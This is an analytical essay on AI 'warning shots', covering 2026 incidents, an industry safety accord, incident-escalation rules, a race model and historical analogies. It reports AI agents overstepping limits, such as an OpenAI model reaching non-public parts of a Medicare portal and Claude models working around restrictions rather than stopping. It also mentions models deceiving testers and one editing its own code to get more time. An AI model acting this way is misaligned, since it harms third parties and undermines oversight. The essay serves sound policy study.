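In 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of incidents that tested whether people act on warning shots. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the best-known case, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare reached what the Australian government says were non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI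 and the government agree that there is no evidence that the model accessed patient records, but they disagree about whether it also wrote files to a government server.

The breach seems to have done little immediate harm, but news of it travelled slowly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from press reports and OpenAI's account. The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI found it about eight weeks later, in mid-August, and emailed the government on 10 September, almost four weeks after that. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, alerted the national cyber security authorities on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

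The agency affected asked its first question 96 days after the breach. The breach went undetected for more than half of that time, but twelve of the days came after the warning had reached the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, which emails and texts revealed. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, focused on the company's delay, saying that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

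Anthropic, another leading developer, reported on 9 October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In July, a model sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia, and the police objected that the company had taken two months to detect and report it.

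On 29 September, six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some for five commitments, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. By the end of December, each company is to set up a team that monitors the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical safeguards. By the end of January 2027, it is to have basic internal rules for those safeguards, and it will try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check that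 it is complying. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Whether the incidents caused the response

Some of the responses clearly followed from the incidents. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which addresses what had gone wrong. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. He would have had no reason to do either without the breach.

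The accord is harder to explain. The companies signed it five days after the breach became public on 24 September. Six competitors and a government could hardly have worked out four commitments from scratch in five days, so they had probably begun before the breach became public. Earlier incidents may have contributed, including one in July involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but the order of events alone can't show that they did.

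The accord only partly fits the incidents. Safety teams and outside auditors are a sensible answer to agents whose misbehaviour goes unnoticed for weeks. But Albanese mainly complained about late disclosure, and none of the five dated commitments requires a company to tell a government about an incident within a set time. If the accord had been mainly a response to the Medicare breach, such a rule would have been an obvious thing to include.

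Public opinion is another possible cause. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults held that view, and only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures show how many people were worried in the autumn of 2026, but not whether the incidents caused their worry.

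The polls also complicate the comparison with a fire alarm. When almost three quarters of adults tell a pollster they worry about human survival, worry is no longer embarrassing. Making concern acceptable may be necessary for action, but people in a burning building also know to head for the exit, and there is no similar agreement on what to do about AI.

The incidents probably helped make an accord of this kind easier to reach, but the evidence doesn't show that they were decisive. In any case, the responses dealt with the danger the incidents had exposed, that of AI agents doing things nobody has authorised. Governments can take that danger seriously without expecting, or preparing for, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

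### Deciding in advance what to escalate

Governments can speed up the last links by deciding beforehand which events call for a response. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a rule modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would write a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

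Such a rule would have required OpenAI to report the breach in mid-August, shortening the Medicare delay by almost four weeks, but it would not have helped with the eight weeks before that. The rule might not have applied, since Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released systems, and OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its training and evaluation activity.

Thresholds can also be set in the wrong place. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident, applied them to ten documented incidents, then varied the details to see when the result changed. The first two criteria cover whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls under an exclusion, such as one for military uses. The third sends a few types of event straight to escalation even without confirmed harm, including help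 with weapons of mass destruction and a developer's loss of control over its system. The fourth groups incidents that share a root cause. The rest cover the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, its reversibility, and near misses.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded under the criteria. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that accumulates. In one case, users of an AI system generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but all of them together would rate 4 or 5. The case met the criteria only because assessors were allowed to consider the images as a group.

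Gomez and colleagues find that existing laws often lack such provisions. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, mostly require confirmed harm before a developer has to report, and they assess incidents one at a time. SB 53 sets some of its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the Medicare breach fell far below both. The EU law instead refers to "serious harm" to health without setting a level that a developer could measure. The ten incidents were hand-picked, so they show several ways these laws could miss something important, but not how often they would.

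For societal warning signs, the most relevant problem is that these systems record events, while some harms have no clear beginning and no single incident to report. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting a continuing condition like this as an incident would set off a constant alarm, but the system would miss it entirely otherwise.

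Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banking, in which an abnormal change in the rate of harm triggers a response. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they set a tolerance and escalate when losses exceed it. The same approach could work for larger social changes. Suppose 2 per cent of a country's clerical jobs disappear in an ordinary year, and the government has set a tolerance of 3 per cent. A year in which 5 per cent disappear would trigger a review, even though no single redundancy would count as an incident. The review would still have to work out whether AI was responsible and whether more losses were likely to follow.

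### Whether a warning shot would slow a race

Even a government that understands a warning may decide that slowing down is too risky. Tan (2026) makes this argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model of two rivals racing to deploy AGI. Tan concludes that a warning shot, meaning a disaster short of extinction such as a Chernobyl for AI, would not by itself make rivals cooperate, although many people expect it to.

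In the model, V is the value of a safe AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the probability that it is safe. If it isn't, both sides suffer a catastrophe of cost D. The side that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so D does not affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π).

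For example, suppose V is 30, I is 10, π is 0.8, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Suppose a warning shot then convinces both sides that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 instead of 100.

| Believed cost of catastrophe | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 500 | −86 | −100 | 14 |

Both sides expect to lose by deploying, and to lose far more after the warning shot. But following is still exactly 14 worse than leading, so they race anyway. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", which widens as D rises.

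A warning shot could even speed up the race. Suppose each side thinks its own AGI has a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's only 0.75. Deploying first then seems to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.05. If the warning shot raises each side's estimate of the harm from a catastrophe from 100 to 500, the value of that reduction rises from 5 to 25.

The key assumption is that waiting doesn't make anyone safer, because the rival will deploy anyway. If both sides could wait, each would get zero, which is better than −6 and much better than −86, and the size of the catastrophe would matter a great deal. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice this way and find that mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins,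 while his describes a race already under way. That distinction is fair, but a sufficiently alarming event might lead rivals to reconsider whether the race has to continue.

Even on Tan's assumptions, an accident that shows AI to be less controllable than developers had believed could slow the race, unless the prize were very large. Tan treats a warning shot as news about D, the cost of a catastrophe, but it could just as well be news about π, the probability that a system is safe. Unlike D, π does not cancel out. If both sides lowered it from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize needed to make leading worthwhile would double from 12.5 to 25. They would then stop racing for a prize of 20 but continue for a prize of 30, though in that case the advantage of leading would fall from 14 to 2.

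Tan allows that a warning shot could work indirectly, by persuading governments to change the payoffs. They could require developers to deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without a safety certificate. They could also guarantee the loser part of the prize. In the example with D at 100, a guaranteed share of 40 per cent would raise the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two sides combined. Reliable monitoring would also help, because a side that knew its rival was years behind could wait, although Tan expects a sprint once both are close. The White House Accord's external audits could supply a little of that monitoring, but they cover only American companies, and the race Tan has in mind is between the United States and China.

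## What each shift implies for warning and preparation

In Tan's model, the two rivals understand a warning and race anyway. Warnings of RTAI can also fail in simpler ways. There may be no sign, people may see a sign without recognising it as the start of something larger, or they may recognise it too late to act. The most likely failure depends on the shift. The times in the table come from the invented index of AI's impact.

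| Shift | Is there a sign? | Do people recognise it? | Is there time to act? | Suitable preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | None before RTAI itself | Yes, once RTAI has arrived | Little or none | Safeguards built in advance |
| Rapid | Yes, and it is hard to miss | Probably | About ten months | Triggers, frequent monitoring and ready plans |
| Accelerated | Yes | Yes, but they underestimate the pace | Six or seven years, fewer than people expect | The same, with growth stated in doubling times |
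| Incremental | Yes, in many small steps | Perhaps never | About 18 years | Adaptation and ordinary regulation |

### The jump as the first sign

People would probably recognise a radical shift quickly. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) imagined a secret research programme that would transform society all at once, and one striking event can get people's attention when a series of smaller ones has not. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By October 1957 most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had atom and hydrogen bombs and had tested an intercontinental missile, but they became alarmed only when it launched Sputnik, even though one American admiral dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch".

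Sputnik itself did no damage, so the United States had time to respond to what it implied. In a radical shift, people see no sign before RTAI itself, so they can only start responding after the change has begun. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a takeoff from below human level to far above it within months or minutes would leave very little time to work out how to control AI if people had not already done so.

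Preparation for a radical shift therefore can't depend on anyone noticing a change in society. One option is to look for danger before release. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. They want governments to have the expertise and access to test advanced systems before deployment. Such testing would give officials some notice even when the public had none, though it would not help with a programme kept hidden from the testers.

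Some agreements are also possible only in advance. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. They could agree to share while neither knew who would win, but the winner would have no reason to make such an agreement afterwards.

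### Months of notice for institutions that need years

A rapid shift would be hard to miss, but governments might not be able to respond in time.

To illustrate this, Forethought imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the American side would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

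This is a thought experiment plus one participant's recollection, so it doesn't measure how fast institutions can move. Governments sometimes act within days in an emergency, but usually with the laws, staff and agreements they already have. New ones take much longer. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians typically serve terms of several years. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about unemployment. A government can wait for job losses before it pays out more support, but setting up the schemes to do so takes years of legislative and administrative work.

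AI could speed up the response as well as the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, treats accelerating progress as plausible enough to plan for and concludes that developers would eventually have to use AI to speed up their work on reducing risks. Officials would need to do the same, but procurement rules and privacy concerns may keep them from using the best systems. They could remove those obstacles now, but deciding how far to trust the AI's advice would be harder, because the systems giving it would be about as new as the ones causing the problem.

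### Mistaking a curve for a line

On the accelerated route, people see the change and have several years to respond, but they are likely to overestimate how long they have, like the observer in the example who assumed a steady pace.

Experiments on the coronavirus pandemic suggest that this mistake is common. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7 per cent. Participants were estimating the recent past, which should be easier than predicting the future.

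People underestimate exponential growth less when it is described by its doubling time than by its daily growth rate. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which participants estimated how many people a disease would infect. The correct answer was about a million. When researchers said that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, the median guess was 15,000 and 90 per cent of participants showed the bias. When researchers said that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, the median guess was 256,000 and 67 per cent showed the bias. Knowing about the bias helps less. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most participants expected other people to underestimate the growth, and then underestimated it themselves.

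Professional forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which participants expected much less improvement on three benchmarks than language models went on to achieve. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress even more than the experts did. In spring 2026 the institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert said 3.4 hours. A new result put the figure at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

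But forecasters can learn. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one large miss, on a cybersecurity benchmark where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. It attributes this partly to forecasters not extending the existing trend. Forecasters can avoid much of this error by plotting the data and continuing the curve. It is less certain that anyone will listen to them, since the 2025 forecasts also overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

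Forecasters may not know the growth rate precisely, and small differences compound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power language models need for the same performance falls about threefold each year, but the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, a factor of two gives a 16-fold saving, three gives 81-fold, and six gives almost 1,300-fold. A law that applies only to systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could soon miss systems as capable as those it was written for. The report therefore suggests that regulators use frameworks that can adapt as the rate of progress changes.

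### Triggers, monitoring and ready plans

The rapid and accelerated shifts both have warning signs, but people can use them only if they check often and know what to do next. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose observable triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would call into question any plan that assumes AGI is a long way off.

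Governments should base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, but they can base help for workers on job losses and changes in productivity. This distinction matters most in a rapid shift, because a government that waited for effects on society before acting on security would lose any warning the capabilities had given. Governments should fund research and training whatever the forecasts say.

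Checking for warning signs once a year would be too slow. If a ten-month warning period began at a random time, an annual review would miss it one time in six. Monthly reviews would detect it about two weeks after it began, on average. Sarma and colleagues suggest following several indicators in real time, as financial firms do. These include the length of tasks AI can complete and how much help AI researchers say they get from it. AI companies are in the best position to measure how far they have automated their own research, but a company that is the only one to publish such figures may fear for its reputation or invite regulation. A joint commitment or a government-backed agreement could spread that risk.

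RAND's researchers do not recommend trip wires that would automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The researchers conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

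These are good reasons not to fix the response in advance. But governments hadn't committed in advance to act at those earlier milestones, so the record isn't evidence that such commitments fail, though it may show what happens without them. A government could make the review automatic and leave the decision open. When AI crossed a threshold, ministers would have, say, 30 days to choose from plans officials had already prepared, or to explain publicly why they had chosen none. Armed forces already plan for unlikely wars without waiting for experts to agree on the odds, and Sarma and colleagues propose treating sudden advances in AI the same way.

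### Growing used to change

The incremental shift allows the most time to prepare, but it may never produce a moment that anyone treats as a warning. The usual metaphor is a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils. Most of the evidence on whether people also fail to react to gradual change comes from climate change.

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and showed each of them a graph covering about 80 years. Some saw the average winter temperature, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. Both kinds of graph showed equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for the temperature graph. In a further experiment, 73 per cent of those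 who saw a lake graph wrongly thought it contained a sudden shift, as did 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures.

So a change does seem smaller when people see it as gradual. But the participants looked at a graph briefly, which is very different from living through 18 years of change. A rating of 6.6 isn't indifference either, and in another experiment, people who saw the temperature graph rated the impact higher than people who saw no climate data. Liu and colleagues also cite a survey closer to everyday life, in which many Floridians couldn't detect that their local temperature had risen over five years. Respondents' politics and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the actual temperature did.

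According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, every year that AI becomes more capable without a catastrophe could make people who worry about it look more alarmist. Society could also come to depend on AI and become less willing to give it up. The essay contrasts this with two remote dangers that scientists took seriously: that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that a particle collider at CERN would cause a disaster. In both cases, there was a single step to check before anyone took it. When AI capabilities rise slowly, researchers may take each small step without reassessing the risk.

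Events that people once expected to serve as warnings can also become routine. *The Lemoine Effect*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists AI models that deceived their testers and one that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. It says that the world did nothing in response. Companies made commitments in 2026, so that is no longer a fair description, but those commitments don't address slow change.

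Some writers think slow change could itself be the catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes two of them. In Krook's, people hand over more and more decisions to AI without ever challenging it, until they lose control of society. In Kasirzadeh's, risks build up gradually and then combine to cause an irreversible collapse. These scenarios are not findings, but they show how the damage could happen during a long warning period.

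Ordinary regulation suits this shift better than emergency plans. Lawmakers can retrain workers, update liability rules and inspect AI systems as they inspect power stations, and correct any policy that works badly. To avoid growing used to the change, they could also compare each year with a fixed starting point. On the example's index, 55 is only 10 per cent above the previous year's 50, but it is five and a half times the level at which TAI arrived. The lake experiment suggests adding some yes-or-no measures, such as whether AI wrote more than half of a government's official documents that year.

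### Whether slower progress is safer

Slower progress doesn't guarantee better warning. Suppose people who have grown used to AI have a 3 per cent chance each year of recognising that something much larger is coming. Over an 18-year warning period, their total chance of recognising it is 1 − 0.97¹⁸, or about 42 per cent. People shocked by a rapid shift might have a better chance than that in just ten months. But if the yearly chance in the slow case were 10 per cent, the total would be 85 per cent, and many of those who recognised the danger would still have years left to act.

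The best argument for slow progress is that it lets people correct their mistakes, even ones they didn't foresee. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reports this view among optimists. They expect developers to learn more at each stage and add safeguards as they go, while the public has time to observe, debate and respond. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* partly supports this view. Engineers who make small changes are more likely to catch a fault before it becomes a disaster, and outsiders have more time to stop a project that looks unsafe.

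Small steps can still be dangerous because their risks add up. Fifty steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster have a combined risk of about 39 per cent. Correction also works only for reversible mistakes, and the changes TAI brings are practically irreversible by definition. Even so, the essay concludes that slow takeoff is probably safer overall. That seems right for the incremental shift too, because people who miss one warning get another chance, which they would not get in a radical shift.

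### Whether policy neglects the smaller transformation

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complained that many people in AI policy were preparing for RTAI to arrive suddenly, with little warning, and paying relatively little attention to what might come before it. They thought this was a mistake, partly because they considered a sudden arrival very unlikely, but they also had two other reasons.

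The first is that TAI could cause a catastrophe by itself, for example by making biological or nuclear weapons more dangerous. They argued that work aimed only at radical shifts, such as research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), would then be irrelevant, and that solving coordination problems between states would matter much more. This understates the value of alignment research, because the agents that broke into websites in 2026 fell far short of RTAI and better alignment would have helped with them. But the general point holds, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants can still help that user build a weapon.

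Their other reason is that the way society handles TAI may affect how it handles RTAI. In Forethought's example, a small group uses AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. A more powerful AI might later be able to restore a balance of power, but the group would control that AI too. Less dramatic choices can also have lasting effects. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may affect how large an automated army each country has when RTAI arrives.

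Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone knew the field well, but they didn't count papers, staff or grants, so it is hard to say how lopsided it was. Their description fits less well now, since several of the accounts of gradual loss of control date from 2025 and RAND's recommendations cover job losses as well as sudden dangers.

Recent forecasts support the case for taking TAI seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. These levels are close to TAI and RTAI respectively. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8 and a combined 35 per cent to levels 9 and 10. A policy that prepared only for RTAI would leave out an outcome they considered just as likely.

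### What a 5 per cent chance is worth

A low probability isn't enough to show that people should neglect the radical shift, since the harm might be very large. Suppose its probability is 5 per cent, a figure that depends largely on how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. Let R be the harm that one unit of effort, such as a year of a researcher's time, averts if the shift is radical. Let G be the harm that a unit of effort on the three gentler shifts averts if one of those happens instead. Effort on the radical shift is the better use when

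0.05 × R > 0.95 × G, or R / G > 19.

It must therefore prevent more than 19 times as much harm per unit. The threshold is 9 times at a probability of 10 per cent and 99 times at 1 per cent.

The ratio could be that high if very few people were working on the radical shift. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this kind of argument about AI that arrives early. Many people will have time to work on risks that are decades away, but only people working now can do anything about one that comes soon. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the value of extra work on it is roughly proportional to one divided by the total work it will ever receive. His comparison multiplies three ratios, for which he collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

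- **Probability:** early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI.
- **Relevance:** current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI.
- **Total work:** the later problem would receive ten times as much work.

These median estimates multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the less likely case was about three times as valuable. The individual estimates varied widely, with those for the last ratio ranging from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work later, and there work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable.

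His comparison concerns early and late arrival, while a radical shift could happen at any date. But a radical shift resembles early AI in that no TAI comes first to prompt others to start work. If the other two ratios were the same, a 5 per cent probability would give 1/19 × 1.5 × 10, or about 0.8. Effort on the radical shift would then be slightly less valuable than effort on the others, but more valuable if the harm at stake were twice as large. The numbers are borrowed, so this can't settle the matter, but it shows that other factors could outweigh odds of 19 to 1.

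An advocate of working on the radical shift could go further and argue that only this shift requires early preparation, because in the other three, TAI itself would alert governments and companies, which could then spend far more than anyone spends today. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a reason to doubt this. It argues that societies respond badly to shocks, and that a disaster would lead to useful action only if people had already begun to worry and prepare.

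Some preparations also take longer than the warning period. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares certain kinds of research to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below, so extra workers can't make up for a late start. Ten months of notice is too little for a project that takes two years. If a rapid shift had a probability of 20 per cent and a radical one 5 per cent, there would be a 25 per cent chance that the project had to start before TAI. Starting early would then be worthwhile if it were at least three times as valuable in those cases as waiting would be in the others. This strengthens the case for starting slow projects now, but not for designing them only for a radical shift.

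Waiting has advantages too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that people can accumulate money, train researchers and understand the problem better if they have more time. It suggests that people who can start useful work immediately should focus on AI arriving soon, while funders may achieve more by planning for about 2035. Sarma and colleagues also warn that premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI.

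The threshold of 19 also assumes that preparation for one kind of shift is useless in the others, which is often untrue. A government that hires experts to test AI systems can use them in any of the four shifts. Suppose this general work averts half as much harm in the gentler shifts as work designed for them, and the specialized work does nothing in a radical shift. The general work is then the better choice if 0.05 × R + 0.475 × G is greater than 0.95 × G, so R has to be more than only 9.5 times G instead of 19.

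## The historical argument that radical change has forerunners

How much effort the radical shift deserves depends on how likely it is, and the main reason Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had for thinking it very unlikely was historical. There have been two transformations as large as the one they call RTAI, and each seems to have started with a single critical technology. Set out in steps, the argument is:

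1. Plant domestication came before the agricultural revolution, and steam power came before the industrial revolution.
2. Each technology changed society on a smaller scale before it changed society radically.
3. AI will probably follow the same pattern.
4. TAI will therefore probably come before RTAI.

The second step matters most for warning, because an invention can exist for decades without changing much, and it doesn't warn people who see no change.

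The agricultural case is hard to check because writing didn't exist yet, whereas the records for steam are much better. It isn't clear whether domestication came before the agricultural revolution or was the revolution itself. The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls the development of agriculture the defining feature of the change. There was probably a long period in which people grew a few crops but still lived mostly by hunting and gathering. That period might count as a forerunner, but we can't say whether it changed life as much as electricity did.

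### Steam from Newcomen to the railways

Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of a mine. James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) describes how slowly the technology improved and spread after that. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal for work that Watt's could do with 12.5, and high-pressure engines cut this to 5 by the mid-nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines adopted high pressure early because their coal was so expensive, but it didn't pay in textile mills until engineers invented a better boiler in the early 1840s. The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track.

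Water supplied more of Britain's power than steam until 1830, when each provided 160,000 horsepower. In 1800, steam had provided 35,000 horsepower and water 120,000. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to productivity with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. Steam contributed because workers had more steam power to use and because that power became cheaper. To estimate the effect of the additional power, he multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by steam's share of national income. From 1850 to 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year and the share was 1.2 per cent, which gives about 0.06 percentage points a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06. Railways, which he calculated separately, added 0.26.

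| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam raised output per worker by about 1 per cent in total in the seventy years before 1830, and by about 12 per cent in the next forty. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as those of concentrating industry in large towns, but Crafts thinks these too came mostly after 1850. Even at its peak, steam contributed less each year than computers and telecommunications did in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

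The timing of steam's effects is a problem for the second step of the argument. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main indicator of a transformative technology is a pervasive rise in productivity, and steam produced no such rise until after 1830. They date the industrial revolution from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, so the supposed forerunner showed its effects near the end of the change it was meant to precede. If the revolution's eventual impact was more or less guaranteed by 1810, as Open Philanthropy suggested, the rise in productivity came twenty years too late to serve as a warning.

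A defender could instead date the revolution by living standards. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated in the early decades and caught up with productivity only after the middle of the century. Wrigley likewise finds that incomes and life expectancy improved faster after 1850 than in the two centuries before. On that dating, steam's visible effects came perhaps twenty years before the radical change, so the second step still holds.

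### What people at the time could see

Few people in Britain during the Industrial Revolution thought they were living through such a large change. Wrigley remarks that the man in the street in the 1790s knew all about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that one was also under way in Britain. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, dismissed the possibility of such a change.

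They had a good reason, which an essay on the economics site VoxEU explains. Food, wool, timber, leather and the charcoal for smelting iron all came from the land. A growing economy needed more of everything from a fixed area, so it had to use worse land or work the good land harder. Every earlier period of growth had ended this way, with returns falling until growth stopped.

Coal removed the limit because it held energy that plants had stored over millions of years. By the early eighteenth century it already supplied half the energy used in England and Wales, but only as heat. Motion still came mostly from people and animals, which needed food. The steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could do almost any kind of work. The economists' theory did not account for this, so an observer who took it seriously would have seen the engine as only a useful pump.

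Ricardo did notice some of the effects. According to Knowable Magazine, he added a chapter on machinery to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, conceding that machines could make workers redundant and worse off. But recognising this harm to labourers is very different from expecting an age of lasting growth.

Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, find that the phrase "industrial revolution" first caught on among French, Belgian and German observers, with the earliest use in 1799. Foreign visitors often saw that a new kind of economy was emerging, and usually disliked it. Most educated Britons saw only parts of the process, since large areas of the countryside looked much as they always had. Politicians paid more attention to trade figures than to industry. Before the first census in 1801, a significant minority of educated people believed that the population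 was stagnant or falling, although it was growing fast.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot went furthest, predicting in 1824 that heat engines would bring about a great revolution in the civilised world. This was six years before steam power caught up with water power in Britain. So at least someone who understood the engine and wasn't committed to the theory of fixed land could have read steam as a warning. But we quote Carnot because he turned out to be right, and historians have less reason to quote anyone who expected as much from a technology that didn't bring about such a revolution, such as the hot-air balloon.

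### Two cases, chosen afterwards

Even if both revolutions had forerunners, two cases are very few. When we know nothing about a process except its record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of what will happen next. If something has happened n times out of n, the chance that it won't happen next time is 1 / (n + 2). After two revolutions with forerunners, the chance that a third has none is therefore 1/4, which is hardly "very unlikely". It would take 18 such revolutions in a row to lower the chance to 5 per cent. If steam's effects came too late for it to count, the record is one out of two and the chance is 1/2.

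These estimates show that the judgement needs evidence beyond the historical record. They aren't serious estimates for AI, because nobody has to rely on that record alone.

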